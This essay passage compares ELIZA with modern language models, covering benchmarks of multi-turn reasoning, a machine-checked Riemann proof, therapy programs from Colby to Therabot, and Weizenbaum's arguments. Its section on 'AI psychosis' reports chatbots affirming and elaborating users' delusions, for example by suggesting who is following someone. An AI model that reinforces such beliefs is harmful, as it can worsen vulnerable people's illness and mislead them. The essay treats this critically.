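Sceptics often describe today's chatbots as larger ELIZAs. Shrager makes a version of this claim in a footnote. He thinks language models are more like ELIZA than like the programs that Colby and others built, which represented beliefs explicitly. In his view, a language model also has a script, but it comes from training rather than from an author. Training turns an enormous amount of text into a network of relations between words, and nothing in the network explicitly represents what the words mean.

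He is right that no programmer wrote a definition of "mother" into a language model, though Weizenbaum did tag MOTHER as FAMILY in ELIZA. But the two produce replies very differently. ELIZA picks one keyword in one phrase, applies that keyword's rules and discards nearly everything else. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs the whole conversation so far, including its own unfinished reply, through a long series of calculations that give a probability for every possible next token. These calculations depend on billions of numbers, which training adjusts little by little to improve the predictions.

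Weizenbaum could have fixed the rule in ELIZA's script that produces the reply HOW HAVE I HELPED YOU TO BE HAPPY to "I am not happy". Developers can't fix a language model this way, because a bad reply doesn't come from any single line in it.

Shrager's own paper also undercuts the footnote, because it separates ELIZA from language models on interpretation, which he treats as the core of intelligence. He says ELIZA had no machinery for interpretation, but earlier in the paper he writes that neural networks do interpret, even though their machinery for it is diffuse.

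### Running ELIZA on a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. In *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024) worked out how a transformer could do what ELIZA does. They used a simplified ELIZA that ranks templates instead of keywords and has no LIMIT counter, so it prints a stored line whenever nothing else fits.

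A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token and updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. In the construction, a template with four symbols takes four layers. The first layer determines, for every word, whether the text up to that word fits the first symbol of the template. The second layer does this for the first two symbols, and so on. For `(0 YOU 0 ME)` and "It seems that you hate me", the results are:

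| Layer | Template so far | it | seems | that | you | hate | me |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `0` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | `0 YOU` | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | `0 YOU 0` | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | `0 YOU 0 ME` | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The last word gets a "yes" in the last layer, so the sentence matches the template. Each layer needs two attention heads, because the test for a fixed word such as ME depends on whether the position just before it passed the previous layer, while the test for a 0 depends on whether any position so far did. The network tests all the script's templates at once, so a longer template requires more layers and a longer script requires a wider network.

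ELIZA keeps a number for each rule to record which reply it used last. The transformer has no such record and must work out the answer from the transcript. If a rule has *M* replies and has now come up for the *i*th time, the reply due is

*number of the reply = remainder of i ÷ M* (a remainder of 0 means the last reply)

DOCTOR cycles through four replies about the family, so the fifth mention of a relative brings back the first, TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY. A transformer could reproduce this cycle by using an attention head to count the matches, then choosing the reply from the remainder after dividing by four. It could also find the latest of the four replies in its earlier output and move on to the next.

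The network handles MEMORY similarly. It counts the lines that ELIZA would have stored and subtracts those that already appear among its replies. At "Bullies", it counts five stored lines and none among its replies, so it goes back to the oldest, the one about the boyfriend.

The reply also has to copy some of the user's words. An "induction head" does this by finding where the last few words of the reply occur in the input and copying whatever comes next. If it matches on only one word, it can copy the wrong word from "the dog chased the cat", because two different words follow "the". A head that calculates the position of the next word avoids this problem but needs exact arithmetic.

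Friedman and colleagues then trained small transformers on artificial ELIZA conversations made of random letters, to see which methods they would learn. The networks soon picked the right rule almost every time. They had more trouble copying long passages and keeping track of the memory store, especially after it had emptied. They tended to learn the induction head, and did badly on repetitive text unless their training had included some.

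To find out how the networks kept track of the conversation, the researchers altered one of a network's earlier replies and looked at a later one. The later reply usually changed as it would if the network used its own past replies to track its place in the cycle or the memory store.

Friedman and colleagues' construction shows that a transformer can run ELIZA, but not that ChatGPT runs anything like it. An ELIZA script could also in theory be written to carry out any computation a language model does, so comparing what the two systems could compute in principle won't settle how similar they are. Friedman and colleagues didn't examine real chatbots, and they write that a "substantial gap" separates these from ELIZA. They suggest using their construction to test tools for working out what a neural network does, by checking whether the tools can recover the ELIZA program built into the transformer.

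### "As lost as ELIZA"?

Shrager's footnote also claims that language models can briefly keep up an appearance of understanding, but are "essentially as lost as ELIZA" when the user changes direction or refers to something earlier. He gives no test to support this claim.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, giving them all the information either in one message or over several. Scores were an average of 39% lower when the information came over several messages. The models often made an assumption early, offered a complete answer too soon and then relied on it. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the same team later tested newer models and found a drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming.

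The word "lost" is fair, but the comparison with ELIZA does not fit. No single message in these tests contains enough information to do the task, so a model that loses 39% of its score can only earn the remaining 61% by combining messages. ELIZA could not begin such a task because it never combines information from different messages.

The weakness also seems to be one that training can reduce. *Found in Conversation* (2026) measures this with a recovery rate:

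*recovery rate = (score over several messages after training − score over several messages before) ÷ (score with one message − score over several messages before)*

If a model scored 80 with one message and 50 with several, and training raised the second score to 75, the recovery rate would be 25 ÷ 30, or 83%. On mathematics problems, the method recovered between 75% and 100% of the loss. Weizenbaum thought no script could do the same for ELIZA, because the program itself discarded the information.

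Models of late 2026 still make mistakes of this kind. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight of them and found that spreading a task over several messages lowered accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points. In programming, however, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-message condition. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, the third-placed model scored 74% on one measure but only 36% on the strict one. Letting models reason before they answered improved results by 7 to 14 points. Shrager's remark was already an exaggeration for the models of 2025, and it is much less true of the best current ones, at least in conversations about code.

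### Drawing valid conclusions

Some language models can pass as human in a short Turing test, but Weizenbaum's 1966 criterion for understanding was whether a program could draw valid conclusions from what it was told. In mathematics, people can now check whether a program's conclusions are valid without relying on anyone's impression.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that it proves the right statement and ran it through several checkers written by different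 people. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own checks found it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

Unlike the observers in Weizenbaum's gomoku formula, a proof checker can't be fooled by confident or sympathetic wording into accepting a false step. Claude also couldn't have repeated a proof from its training data, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

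In 1966 Weizenbaum expected that a reader who had followed ELIZA's rules would stop finding the program intelligent. Readers are still working on the explanation of the Riemann proof, although the Lean proof is valid whether or not they finish. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, which still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

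This case supports only limited conclusions. Alpöge and Claude worked together, so the proof doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. Weizenbaum also had in mind exchanges between a student and a teacher, or a program and its user, in which the premises are stated in ordinary language and sometimes conflict. His example was a man who says he isn't married and later mentions his wife.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* tests language models on conversations, in some of which the user considers a change to the task and then accepts or rejects it. Accuracy fell by a further 5.6 points when the user accepted the change and 8.1 points when they rejected it, even though the models did about as well on the changed task as on the original when given either one directly. The results were similar when the whole discussion came in a single message, so spreading it over several messages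 doesn't explain the drop. The models could do both tasks but sometimes misjudged which of the user's statements still applied.

The best current models understand a good deal of mathematics and programming by Weizenbaum's criterion, but they keep track of a changing conversation less reliably. ELIZA with the DOCTOR script fails the criterion on every subject. Anyone who denies that language models understand anything needs to state a different criterion, such as conscious experience.

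### What people think chatbots feel

A language model's ability to write a valid proof is not evidence that it feels anything or cares about the user. Users infer those things from how its replies sound, as some of ELIZA's users did, and its replies sound much better than ELIZA's.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public on how likely AI systems with subjective experience were to exist by various dates. For 2024, the median estimate was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. For 2034, the medians were 25% and 30%.

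Peters (2026) makes the public sound more convinced, writing in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* that in recent surveys a majority claimed that ChatGPT was conscious. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes one of those surveys, by Colombatto and Fleming, more cautiously. It reports that most of the Americans surveyed were willing to attribute "some possibility" of conscious experience to language models, a majority that would include someone who put the chance at 5%.

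Peters, a philosopher at Utrecht University, also doubts that such answers always express beliefs. He lists ten attitudes that a person who says "ChatGPT is conscious" could have. A person might say it because it seems to be the expected answer, or to show loyalty to an online community. A user of Replika, a companion chatbot, might only imagine that it is true, as people do with cartoon characters. Someone else might decide to act as if it were true, just in case. Others do believe it, and some of them resist contrary evidence more than others. The last two attitudes on the list are delusions.

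These people differ in whether they rely on the idea when they reason and make plans, and in whether they give it up when they meet evidence against it. A survey with one question about consciousness can't measure either difference. It can also miss mixed attitudes among people who answer no. Peters points out that a user may sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it. Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew that ELIZA was a program, could have had such an attitude.

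Companies have a commercial reason to encourage users to infer that a chatbot understands them. Replika's owners advertise it as an "empathetic friend" that "cares", but say on a help page that it is not a sentient being. Weizenbaum was not selling ELIZA, though he did tell his users to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist.

### Users led into delusion

Weizenbaum wrote of "delusional thinking" in quite normal people. News reports and social media posts now use "AI psychosis" for cases in which a chatbot seems to strengthen or help create a person's conviction that something imaginary is real. Peters says it is still unclear when believing that a chatbot is conscious counts as a delusion. A false belief alone isn't enough, since a person may have picked it up from advertising and may drop it when somebody explains the mistake.

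The allegation is often the stronger one that a chatbot made someone ill or made an illness worse. A transcript can establish that a program agreed with a false belief and elaborated on it, but not that the person would otherwise have been well. People developed delusions before chatbots existed, and someone may turn to a chatbot because they are becoming ill. Researchers can't separate these possibilities, or estimate how common such cases are, from individual reports. To separate them, they would have to follow similar people who use chatbots to different degrees.

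The comparison with ELIZA suggests why the risk might be greater now. If a user types "I am being followed", DOCTOR prints IS IT BECAUSE YOU ARE BEING FOLLOWED THAT YOU CAME TO ME. The reply accepts the claim but adds nothing to it. A language model can propose who is following her and why, and fit the explanation to everything she has typed so far. It can also give her good reasons to doubt the idea. ELIZA could do neither, so the illusion of understanding accounts for at most part of today's risk.

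### Is it still the "ELIZA effect"?

Turkle thinks people's feelings about chatbots still rest on a deception. *Artificial Intimacy*, an essay in The Common Reader on her new book of the same name, quotes her as calling it a deception whenever a program says "I". She says that someone who names a car projects a personality onto it, whereas chatbots behave in ways that make people "feel seen, heard, and even loved". DOCTOR already did a little of this when it replied "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". On this view, better language strengthens the ELIZA effect and is no reason to retire the term.

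The case against the term "ELIZA effect" starts from Hofstadter's definition, reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into a computer's words. Anyone who thought ELIZA had followed their argument was wrong, but someone who thinks this of a current model may be right. Calling that reaction the ELIZA effect assumes, without checking, that the model did not understand. The term could also lead people to dismiss a correct answer as a trick. The mathematicians who received Alpöge's proof ran the checkers on it rather than dismissing it or taking it on trust.

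Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different inferences. Suppose a user mentions a quarrel with her mother, and twenty messages later the chatbot connects it to her latest message about her boss. If the connection is good, she can fairly conclude that the program used what she told it, which ELIZA's reply to "Bullies" only appeared to do. If she also concludes that the program was worried about her, she is relying only on its wording, as ELIZA's users did.

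## The dispute over computers as therapists

Whether a program really is worried about its user matters more in some uses than in others. Therapy was the first practical use anyone proposed for a program like ELIZA. In February 1966, a month after Weizenbaum's paper appeared, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) described their own program, which they hoped would treat patients, in *A computer method of psychotherapy*.

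Patients could type anything into Colby's program, as with DOCTOR. Selmi, Klein and colleagues (1982) write in *An investigation of computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy in the treatment of depression* that its replies were meant to help as a therapist's do, by questioning, clarifying, reflecting feelings, rephrasing and sometimes interpreting. Colby wanted to make more therapy available, whereas Weizenbaum had chosen the therapist's role because it hid how little ELIZA knew.

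His plan relied on time-sharing. A patient at a typewriter spends most of the session reading, thinking and typing, which leaves the computer free to answer other people. Colby and colleagues expected that a system built for the purpose could handle "several hundred patients an hour". They wrote that the human therapist "would not be replaced" but would help design and run the system, and so would no longer be limited to one patient at a time. They also said the program needed more work before clinical use.

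"A Computer Method of Psychotherapy" (1966), by Kenneth Colby, James Watt and John Gilbert, described the therapist as an "information processor and decision maker" with goals for the next few minutes and for the whole treatment, and rough rules about what to say in which situation. If this description is right, writing a therapist program means finding those rules and writing them down, though that may be very hard. Weizenbaum later quoted the passage against them in *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

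Selmi and colleagues report that almost everyone who used the program felt annoyed or frustrated because it often failed to answer pertinent questions. Weizenbaum's anecdotes, by contrast, describe users captivated by ELIZA. Perhaps people who expect help are harder to please than people trying out a novelty, but nobody compared the two programs on the same users.

### Colby and Weizenbaum fall out

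Weizenbaum and Colby began as allies. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist then at Berkeley, introduced them, according to the passage from McCorduck's history that Shrager quotes. Weizenbaum's list-processing system, SLIP, was running at Stanford, where Colby worked, by 1963, so Colby had early access to Weizenbaum's tools. Colby was a psychiatrist, and Weizenbaum had been getting advice from him before writing a program that imitated a psychiatrist.

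Weizenbaum and Colby later quarrelled over credit as well as ethics. Their papers came out only a month apart, so publication dates can't settle who deserved it. The oldest dated copy of the "Men are all alike" conversation, from 22 March 1965, shows that Weizenbaum had a working therapist script almost a year before either paper. It doesn't show when Colby's program first ran, or which of them first thought of having a computer play a therapist. The idea of using such a program as a treatment is more clearly Colby's. He argued for it in print, and Weizenbaum came to find it appalling.

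Others shared Colby's enthusiasm. In the 1972 interview that Berry and Ciston quote, Weizenbaum recalled that many psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, continued to "bombard me with wow, this is great stuff". The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a network of computer therapy terminals that people could use for a few dollars a session, according to the podcast 99% Invisible.

But the psychiatrists Weizenbaum heard from were those keen enough to contact him, and the profession as a whole seems to have been much less enthusiastic. Selmi and colleagues wrote in 1982 that resistance had held back the use of computers in mental health care, especially for diagnosis, testing and treatment. *The Inhuman Computer / the Too-Human Psychotherapist*, a 1987 article by a supporter of such programs, refers to psychotherapists' "understandable rejection" of programs meant to do part of their work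 in ordinary language.

### Weizenbaum's objection

Weizenbaum set out his objection in the introduction to *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Put in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. To help someone cope with emotional problems, the helper has to share in that person's experience of them, and comes to understand them largely by recognizing them with empathy.
2. Techniques can make this easier for a therapist, but they can't take its place.
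3. A program like ELIZA has a technique and recognizes nothing.
4. So a psychiatrist who thinks such a program could do his job has left out the essential part of the job.

Finally, Weizenbaum asked what a psychiatrist could think he was doing with a patient if he believed that a mechanical parody of one interviewing technique captured anything essential about a human encounter. The same reasoning is a reply to anyone who reports that the program works. If patients do improve with a machine that repeats their words, the repetition was a mechanical procedure even when a human therapist did it, and the machine still doesn't care about them.

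Replies like DOCTOR's "I am sorry" also fail by the standards of the therapy they imitate. Carl Rogers held that a therapist must be genuine, accept the client without conditions, and actually have an empathic understanding of the client. Reflecting the client's words was one way to convey that understanding. DOCTOR reflects the words but has no understanding to convey. Rogers also required that the client perceive the therapist's empathy at least a little. A program might create that perception, but under his theory the perception alone isn't enough.

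The weak point of the argument is its first step, because "help" can mean two things. If Weizenbaum meant that people won't get better unless somebody recognizes their suffering, he made a prediction, and a trial could prove him wrong. If he meant that relief without recognition isn't really therapy, no trial could refute the claim, but Colby could then stop calling the program therapy. A depressed person who sleeps and works again after six weeks with a program may not mind whether it counts as therapy. Weizenbaum would need a further argument that such a person has missed something important.

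His objection also fits some treatments better than others. Selmi and colleagues' program MORTON delivered cognitive-behaviour therapy for depression in six to eight sessions. This therapy teaches patients that thoughts produce moods and that the negative thoughts of depression are nearly always distorted. MORTON could do very little with free text, so it mostly asked multiple-choice questions. In one, a boss yells at an employee, who thinks "I can't do anything right!", and the patient chooses whether the employee will feel anxious, depressed or angry. MORTON then corrected or praised the patient, and it also assigned homework.

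A good deal of therapy is teaching, and people learn from books, which cannot understand them. Weizenbaum's premise that a therapist must understand the patient is much more plausible when the patient is grieving and wants another person to know it.

### No therapist, or a program?

Colby first replied that many patients had nobody to recognize their suffering anyway. Selmi and colleagues report that in 1967 he called it dehumanizing to "herd" thousands of patients into understaffed hospitals, and argued that computers might "rehumanize" people whom the psychiatric system was dehumanizing. They add that the critics often overlooked large state hospitals and community centres that did little but sort patients, often for therapies that were unavailable or inefficient.

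The shortage of therapists is a strong reply to anyone who compares the program with an attentive therapist, since the alternative for a patient on a back ward might have been a few minutes of a doctor's time. But the shortage is a reason to use a program only if the program does some good, and in 1966 Colby had no trial showing that his did.

Computer therapy was also criticized as deceptive. Greg Bryant took this to be the main point of *Computer Power and Human Reason* when he wrote a news item about the book for a psychology magazine in 1978, as he recalls in *My first published criticism of the computer industry*. Colby's defenders could reply that a patient who knows she is using a program isn't deceived. Selmi and colleagues also cite several studies in which patients were willing to give a computer sensitive information, and some preferred it to a clinician, perhaps partly because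 no person was there.

Telling a patient that DOCTOR is a program corrects the false belief that a person is answering. It doesn't tell her how much of what she types the program understands, and in therapy that can be dangerous. Suppose a patient types "I want to die". The scan turns this into YOU WANT TO DIE, which fits the same rule as "I need some help", and the first reply on the list is WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT TO DIE. She may know that DOCTOR is a program and still expect it to have understood what she said, so an honest label would also have to state that it hasn't.

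MORTON was labelled as a computer program, but its wording suggested a person. It introduced itself, wrote in the first person and used the patient's first name, and its first session was meant to establish "rapport". No patient would have taken it for a human, but the designers evidently thought a human manner would help.

Colby went on building these programs, including *Overcoming Depression*. In *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program*, a later chapter about his own program, he introduced himself as "a psychiatrist interested in using computer programs to conduct psychotherapy". His remaining reply, that patients would benefit, therefore mattered most.

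### What happens to people who use ELIZA

Nobody tested Weizenbaum's ELIZA as a treatment in a clinic. Decades later, psychologists in England used versions of it as the comparison program in three randomized trials of MYLO ("Manage Your Life Online"). Like ELIZA, MYLO picks out key terms in what the user types, but its questions are designed to make people look at a problem from different angles. When a user says that her mother's illness makes her sad, MYLO asks how that feeling is right now, and later why it matters to her.

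In all three trials, people chose a problem that was bothering them and discussed it with one program in a single session. They rated their distress before the session, right after it and two weeks later.

*Manage Your Life Online (MYLO)* (Gaffney, Mansell and colleagues, 2013) describes the first trial comparing MYLO with ELIZA, which involved 48 students. Distress, depression, anxiety and stress fell with both programs, though people found MYLO more helpful and said it did more to resolve their problem. *Manage Your Life Online* (Bird, Mansell and colleagues, 2018) describes a repeat of the trial over the internet with students and university staff. Of the 213 who enrolled, 171 used a program. *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving* (Bennion, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial with 112 people aged 51 to 90,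 recruited from an educational organization for retired people. None had a current diagnosis of mental illness.

These are the average distress ratings in the two larger trials, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Trial | Program | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and colleagues | ELIZA | 86 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| | MYLO | 85 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Bennion and colleagues | ELIZA | 47 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
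| | MYLO | 47 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

(Only 67 of the 171 people in the first of these trials answered after two weeks. For the rest, Bird and colleagues carried the previous rating forward, which assumes that they got no better.)

People who used ELIZA did improve. In the students' trial, they did about as well as those who used MYLO. Among the older adults, MYLO users did slightly better after two weeks, but the difference only just reached statistical significance. These results do not necessarily show that Colby was right or that even ELIZA is a passable therapist.

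The trials can't show that, because none of them had a group who used no program. A fall in distress could have several sources:

*fall in distress = effect of the replies + effect of putting the problem into words + what would have happened anyway*

The third term could be large. The researchers asked for people with a problem that was upsetting them at the time, and people are most likely to volunteer when a problem is near its worst. Many such problems ease within two weeks. Comparing the two programs removes this term, since it should be about the same in both groups. That leaves mainly the difference between the effects of MYLO's replies and ELIZA's. We would expect a small difference if both sets of replies helped, or if neither did.

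Comparing the two programs doesn't control as well for the effect of writing about a problem. In the students' trial, people spent an average of 13 minutes with MYLO and 5 with ELIZA, while the older adults averaged 24 and 15. MYLO's users therefore probably wrote more about their problems, so any advantage it had could come from the writing. To isolate the effect of the replies, a trial would need another group that spent as long typing about a problem on a blank page.

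*Talking to a computer about emotional problems* (Slack and Slack, 1977) describes a study in which 32 people each had one interview with a doctor and one with a computer. Once the computer had established which matters were important, it asked the person to talk about them into a microphone. The computer understood nothing of what they said, so any relief from talking this way comes from the talking itself and from having been asked.

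Bird and colleagues admit that they can't rule out natural recovery, but argue that the immediate fall, after sessions of about ten minutes, is less likely to be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Their other measure casts doubt on this argument. Both larger trials also used a standard questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress. It asks about the past week, yet total scores in the ELIZA groups fell straight after the session, from 30.3 to 25.6 among the students and from 28.5 to 20.6 among the older adults.

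A few minutes with ELIZA can't have changed the week before. Either people answer such questions more mildly the second time, or they felt better and remembered the week more kindly. Feeling better would be a real if modest benefit, but if people simply give milder answers when asked again, the immediate falls in distress are suspect too.

Straight after the session, the older adults rated ELIZA's helpfulness at an average of 1.4 out of 10 and MYLO's at 2.9, although their distress had just fallen by a point and a half. People can be wrong about what helped them, but these users seem more likely to have felt a bit better after setting out a problem than to have felt understood. Their low ratings are also hard to reconcile with Weizenbaum's account of users who quickly became attached to the program.

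### A language model against a waiting list

Colby's proposal was impractical in 1966, but language models have made it practical because they can follow what a patient is describing. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the stronger tests so far. The trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built on a language model and trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. The researchers recruited 210 adults who had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to receive Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

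After four weeks, depression scores, measured on a scale of 0 to 27, had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot.

The waiting list supplies the number that the MYLO trials lacked. People who got nothing improved by 2.6 points, over 40% of the improvement in the Therabot group. The other 3.5 points are good evidence that having Therabot did people some good. (Without the waiting list, Therabot would have seemed to be worth all 6.1.)

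Not all of Therabot's results are evidence that its replies helped. Its users spent more than six hours with it on average, putting their troubles into words, and they knew they were getting the new treatment, while people on the waiting list knew they weren't. Giving a third group ELIZA for the same four weeks would help separate the effect of the replies from those of writing and expectation, although many of that group would probably stop using it within days.

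The result counts against Weizenbaum if his first step was a prediction. Nothing in the trial suggests that Therabot has empathy, yet people with real symptoms got better using it. They also rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist. Weizenbaum would have answered that this rating measures what the patient feels, and that he had known since the 1960s how easily a program could produce the feeling. He would be right about what the rating measures, but the fall in symptoms is a separate result, and he could discount it only by saying that relieving symptoms was never what mattered.

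The trial supports Colby's position less strongly than the scores suggest. Its control group was on a waiting list, which is a fair stand-in for the patients he worried about, who had no therapist, but the trial didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in when a user seemed to be in danger or Therabot gave a bad answer. This resembles the role Colby had in mind for the therapist who runs the system. Such monitoring is feasible with 106 users over four weeks, but much less so with several hundred patients an hour.

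## Weizenbaum's case that humans and machines differ

Weizenbaum's objection to computer therapists was part of a wider argument. He thought that people learn certain things only by living a human life, that no computer can learn them in the same way, and that people should make the decisions that depend on them. He set out the full argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976, starting from an idea he had used for nearly the opposite purpose in his 1967 paper.

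### Understanding well enough for a purpose

In 1967 Weizenbaum was still trying to make computers understand people, and wanted to work out what that would mean. He took "recognize" literally, as "know again". In his view, a reader recognizes patterns in a sentence and uses them to recreate the writer's thought, so the reader's understanding depends partly on the sentence and partly on what the reader brings to it.

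Each person brings a "belief structure" to a conversation, a term Weizenbaum took from the social psychologist Robert Abelson. It may be quite logical about the person's profession and full of contradictions on more emotional subjects. Everything that has happened to a person goes into it. Any two people therefore have some basis for understanding each other, if only because both had mothers, but they have less if their lives have differed radically. Since no two lives are the same, nobody understands anyone else completely, and no test can establish for certain that one person has understood another.

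Weizenbaum's account of human understanding helps the case for machines. If understanding required forming the same mental images as the speaker, he wrote, no human would understand any other. People understand each other "within acceptable tolerances", which depend on the purpose. A pharmacist can understand a prescription without knowing how the doctor feels about the patient. So someone who insists that machines will never understand a certain idea can mean only that they won't understand it well enough for purposes he considers unsuitable for machines. They could still handle the idea symbolically, and Weizenbaum thought they would then be no worse off than he was, as a man, trying to understand female jealousy.

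His new version of ELIZA understood a little geometry in this sense. After typing some formulas, a user told it that the radius of a ball was 10 and asked for the area. The program had no information about whether a ball was a circle or a sphere, so it asked. The user said no to a circle and yes to a sphere, and the program printed 1256.6359. Later the user typed that a globe was a sphere before asking for its area, and the program answered without asking anything.

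Weizenbaum concluded that programs like this one "understood what they were being told", because they met his test for when people feel understood. But people can feel understood without being understood. The program's correct answers and its use of what the user had typed are better evidence for his conclusion.

### What people learn from human lives

Weizenbaum had earlier given a lifetime's experience as his reason for not demanding perfect understanding from anybody. In his 1976 book he used the same idea against machines, arguing that every person has such experience and no computer can have it.

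Weizenbaum wrote that an organism is "defined, in large part, by the problems it faces", and that people face problems no machine could be made to face. The physicist Daniel Greenberger quoted this passage in *Book-review complaint* (1977), a letter to *Physics Today* defending Weizenbaum's book. People fall ill, bring up children and know that they will die. A computer can calculate a patient's chance of surviving an operation without facing that risk itself.

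Weizenbaum also argued that people know some things because they have human bodies, and that describing this knowledge in symbols always leaves out something that matters for some human purposes. He argued that people learn other things only because other people have treated them as human beings. A baby whose parents feed and comfort her learns that she can rely on them long before she can say so or understand it if told.

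He thought much of this knowledge can't be put into words, let alone rules. He described how he and his wife used to stand over their sleeping children and understand each other without speaking. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, disagreed. *Idle Worship*, a magazine review of the book, quotes him as saying that only the lack of a powerful enough logical calculus had kept researchers from formalizing every aspect of the real world. He added, "I am currently working on that problem."

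Weizenbaum's best example is a dinner invitation. The computer scientist Roger Schank had designed programs that translated sentences into networks of basic concepts. Weizenbaum accepted that such a program might represent the meaning of "Will you come to dinner with me this evening?", but he couldn't see how it would understand that a shy young man asking this was expressing a desperate longing for love.

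Weizenbaum still accepted that computers could be intelligent. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), he quoted his statement in the book that he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could attain, at least in principle. He thought a computer might learn from its own experience of the world as well as from what programmers wrote down, and he was willing to call this its socialization. But he argued that this socialization would have to differ from a human being's, so the computer's intelligence would always be "alien" to human intelligence in some matters.

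Weizenbaum was inconsistent about how many human matters are alien to computer intelligence. In the reply to McCarthy, he called it alien with respect to "a certain range of human affairs". In a passage from the book that appears in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joesph Weizenbaum*, he wrote that it must always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns". His premises support the narrower claim fairly well. The broader one is hard to believe, because cancer is a genuine human problem and a program that finds a tumour on a scan has helped with it. By Weizenbaum's own standard of 1967, the program has understood the scan well enough for that purpose.

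### Judgment and calculation

The book's subtitle is *From Judgment to Calculation*. According to a passage that David Berry quotes in *Judging Computation* (2024), "judgment" is not the proper word for a computer's decision, because the computer applies logic and its decision is "nothing more than a determined calculation" with only one possible outcome.

But a single outcome can't be what separates the two. Today's language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently, and nobody would call that judgment. A good judge might reach the same verdict every time she heard the same case, and if the brain obeys the laws of physics, her decision may be as determined as a computer's.

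Berry applies Weizenbaum's distinction to ChatGPT and argues that its output is a computed decision, the result of a cascade of logical functions. This accurately describes the machinery, but a similar description of signals passing between brain cells would seem to leave no room for human judgment either. The distinction is more convincing if it concerns what goes into a decision.

Weizenbaum's main example was the judge. McCarthy had asked him in a debate what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and McCarthy's own answer was "nothing". Suppose a judge must decide whether to imprison a mother of two small children. We can tell a computer the permitted sentences, the woman's record and the rate at which similar offenders reoffend. The judge should also have some idea of what a year without their mother is like for children of that age, and has to decide how much that should count.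 Weizenbaum would say that the judge knows what it is like from having been a child herself, and that no calculation can settle how much it should count until somebody has chosen the weights.

McCarthy could reply that people can describe childhood to a computer and that lawmakers can choose the weights. Weizenbaum didn't need to refute this. In the passage that Berry quotes at greatest length, Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of their decisions may even be "correct", but that they ought not to be given such tasks.

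### "Cannot" and "ought not"

The book therefore contains claims about what computers cannot do and claims about what people ought not to let them do. They need different premises, and different things would count against them:

| Claim | What it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computers cannot understand some human matters as people do | This understanding comes from living a human life, and no computer can live one | A machine with something very like a human body and upbringing |
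| Computers cannot do the tasks that involve those matters | Nobody can do these tasks well without understanding them as people do | A computer that does them well |
| We ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom | No computer is wise yet | A wise computer |
| We ought not to let computers decide some matters even if they decide correctly | The basis of a decision matters as well as the result | A good argument that only the result matters |

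Weizenbaum's case relied little on the claim that there are tasks computers can't do, though critics often took him to be making it. He gave a moral argument against letting computers act as judges, which would be unnecessary if he believed they couldn't do the job.

Later writers like to quote Weizenbaum's claim about wisdom, but it is weaker than it sounds. His reason was that nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise, and he used the word "now" in both the reason and the conclusion. The argument is therefore about the computers of 1976, and it has to be reconsidered for each new generation of machines.

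Weizenbaum's stronger argument is that a computer would always reach even its correct decisions "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". A program might find patterns in past cases and always give the sentence that the wisest judge in the country would have given. The prisoner would serve the same time, but the decision wouldn't come from somebody who knows what it is to lose a year of one's life. Whether the prisoner has lost anything important is a moral question that improving the software wouldn't settle. Some things people want from each other do depend on who they come from. An apology is worth little if a machine wrote and sent it without the offender's knowledge, even if the offender would have used the same words.

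The argument is much less plausible when people want only the result. A patient with a tumour wants the scan read correctly and would be foolish to prefer a worse reading because a human made it.

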